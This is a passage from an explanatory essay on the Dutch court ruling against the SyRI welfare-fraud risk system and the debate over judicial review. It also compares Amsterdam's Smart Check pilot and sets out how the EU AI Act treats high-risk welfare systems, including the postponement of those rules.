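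The Hague District Court's *Uitspraak Nº C-09-550982-HA ZA 18-388 (English)* (2020) lists seven claimants against the state: a human rights lawyers' committee, two privacy and civil rights groups, an association of mental health practices, two individuals and the Landelijke Cliëntenraad, a national council that represents people who receive benefits. *Dutch anti-fraud system violates human rights, court rules* (Jacobson, 2020) reports that the country's largest trade union federation also joined the case. Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, submitted a brief warning of the threat to the poorest in particular.

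The court applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A government may interfere with this right only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim such as the country's economic well-being, and is necessary in a democratic society. To be necessary, the interference must be proportionate, meaning that the public benefit must justify the intrusion.

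On 5 February 2020, the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8, and the government had to stop using the system. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that governments may use new technology for it. But the state kept SyRI's risk models secret, and the law did not require it to tell people that the system had processed their data. People therefore could not check whether the system had treated them correctly, and the court could not check whether the models relied on prejudice, for example against poor people or migrants. This lack of transparency was central to the court's finding that the law was disproportionate because it did not strike a fair balance between preventing fraud and protecting privacy.

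The court did not decide whether the statute was clear enough to count as a proper legal basis, because it failed the test of necessity anyway. The court identified a risk of discrimination but did not find that SyRI had discriminated. It also did not prohibit governments from linking databases to find fraud, so a more open system with better safeguards might be lawful. The government did not appeal, so no higher court reviewed the reasoning.

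### What a right adds to advice

The Participation Council in Amsterdam and the national clients' council both represented people on benefits. Amsterdam continued after the Participation Council objected in a letter, but the national government had to stop after the clients' council and other plaintiffs objected in court. The plaintiffs could win without the support of a majority of voters or legislators because the court only had to find that the law violated a right.

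The authorities had been able to use SyRI since 2014, but the case against it began only in 2018 and ended in 2020. Few people who depend on welfare could pay for two years of litigation, so they needed organisations willing to act for them. Those organisations chose the arguments, and residents of the neighbourhoods where SyRI operated had no vote on that choice. The ruling nevertheless protected all of those residents, including those who had never heard of the case.

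A right also protects people only against what it covers. Amsterdam published its use of Smart Check, disclosed the 15 facts behind the score and tested for bias, so the argument that succeeded against SyRI would have been much weaker against Smart Check, though a court might still have found the intrusion disproportionate. The right to privacy would not have obliged the city to simplify its paperwork or to build the algorithm de Zwart suggested, which would find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied, whereas an advisory council can at least propose such changes.

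Individual appeals can also offer protection. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of what benefit recipients think of AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased their trust and did not change their basic opposition. But an appeal can correct a wrong decision even for someone who distrusts the system, so its small effect on trust is a poor reason to omit it. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in a system's development.

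### Should judges overrule a parliament?

The main objection to the SyRI ruling is democratic, because voters can remove legislators but not judges. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that citizens reasonably disagree about what rights require, and that settling these disagreements by a majority vote of elected representatives treats citizens as equals. Judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote, so on this view judicial review replaces a majority of representatives with a majority of judges, which can be two people on a Dutch panel of three.

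The American legal scholar John Hart Ely made the influential argument that courts have good reason to intervene when the political process works badly, for instance when a majority can ignore a minority because it never needs that minority's votes. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, a small share of its residents, and most voters don't expect a fraud investigator to look through their bank records. Unlike an ethnic minority, however, welfare recipients are a changing group. Any voter might need benefits after losing a job, which gives the majority some reason to treat recipients decently.

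A second reply rests on Dutch law. The constitution forbids judges to test acts of parliament against the constitution itself, but requires them not to apply acts that conflict with treaty provisions binding on everyone. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* describes the court's review in these terms. Parliament had therefore accepted this limit by approving the Convention. This reply is weakened by the fact that legislators in the 1950s could not have foreseen how judges would apply the Convention to data analysis.

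The best defence of the ruling is that it left most of the decision to parliament. The court objected mainly to secrecy and missing safeguards, which parliament could correct in a new law. Voters and legislators also need to know how a system selects people before they can debate whether it is fair. The democratic objection would be much stronger if the court had ruled that no government may profile benefit claimants, a fixed prohibition like the one in Germany's guidelines on crash victims.

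### What European Union law requires

The European Union's *AI Act*, a regulation adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules for uses of AI that it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Smart Check only recommended investigations, but it would probably have qualified, because such systems count as high-risk whenever they profile people, even if they only prepare a decision that a human makes.

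Article 27 of the 2024 text requires a public body to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses such a system. The assessment must cover:

- how, how long and how often the body will use the system
- which groups it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them
- how people will oversee it
- what the body will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The body must then send the results to a supervisory authority, but it does not need the authority's permission to proceed.

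Article 27 does not require the body to consult the people affected, though an explanatory passage in the Act suggests that it could involve their representatives where appropriate. The EU's data protection law, which already applies, goes slightly further. Organisations must assess the impact of high-risk uses of personal data and seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". Dutch welfare law is stricter than either and requires every municipality to give recipients or their representatives an early opportunity to advise on policy proposals, although the municipality need not follow the advice.

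The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before then. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the category that includes welfare systems. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready, and only one had appeared by October 2026. A city that introduced a system like Smart Check in December 2026 would therefore have to comply with data protection law and the Human Rights Convention, but not yet with Article 27.

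Amsterdam carried out a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment for Smart Check, though the AI Act did not require them. The assessments did not prevent bias in the pilot, and the Participation Council still had no power to stop the pilot. Mandatory assessments could help more where a government would otherwise keep a system secret. The 2024 text of the Act requires public bodies to enter a summary of their findings in an EU database and to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. A group like the national clients' council could then learn enough about a system to challenge it before it had been running for years.
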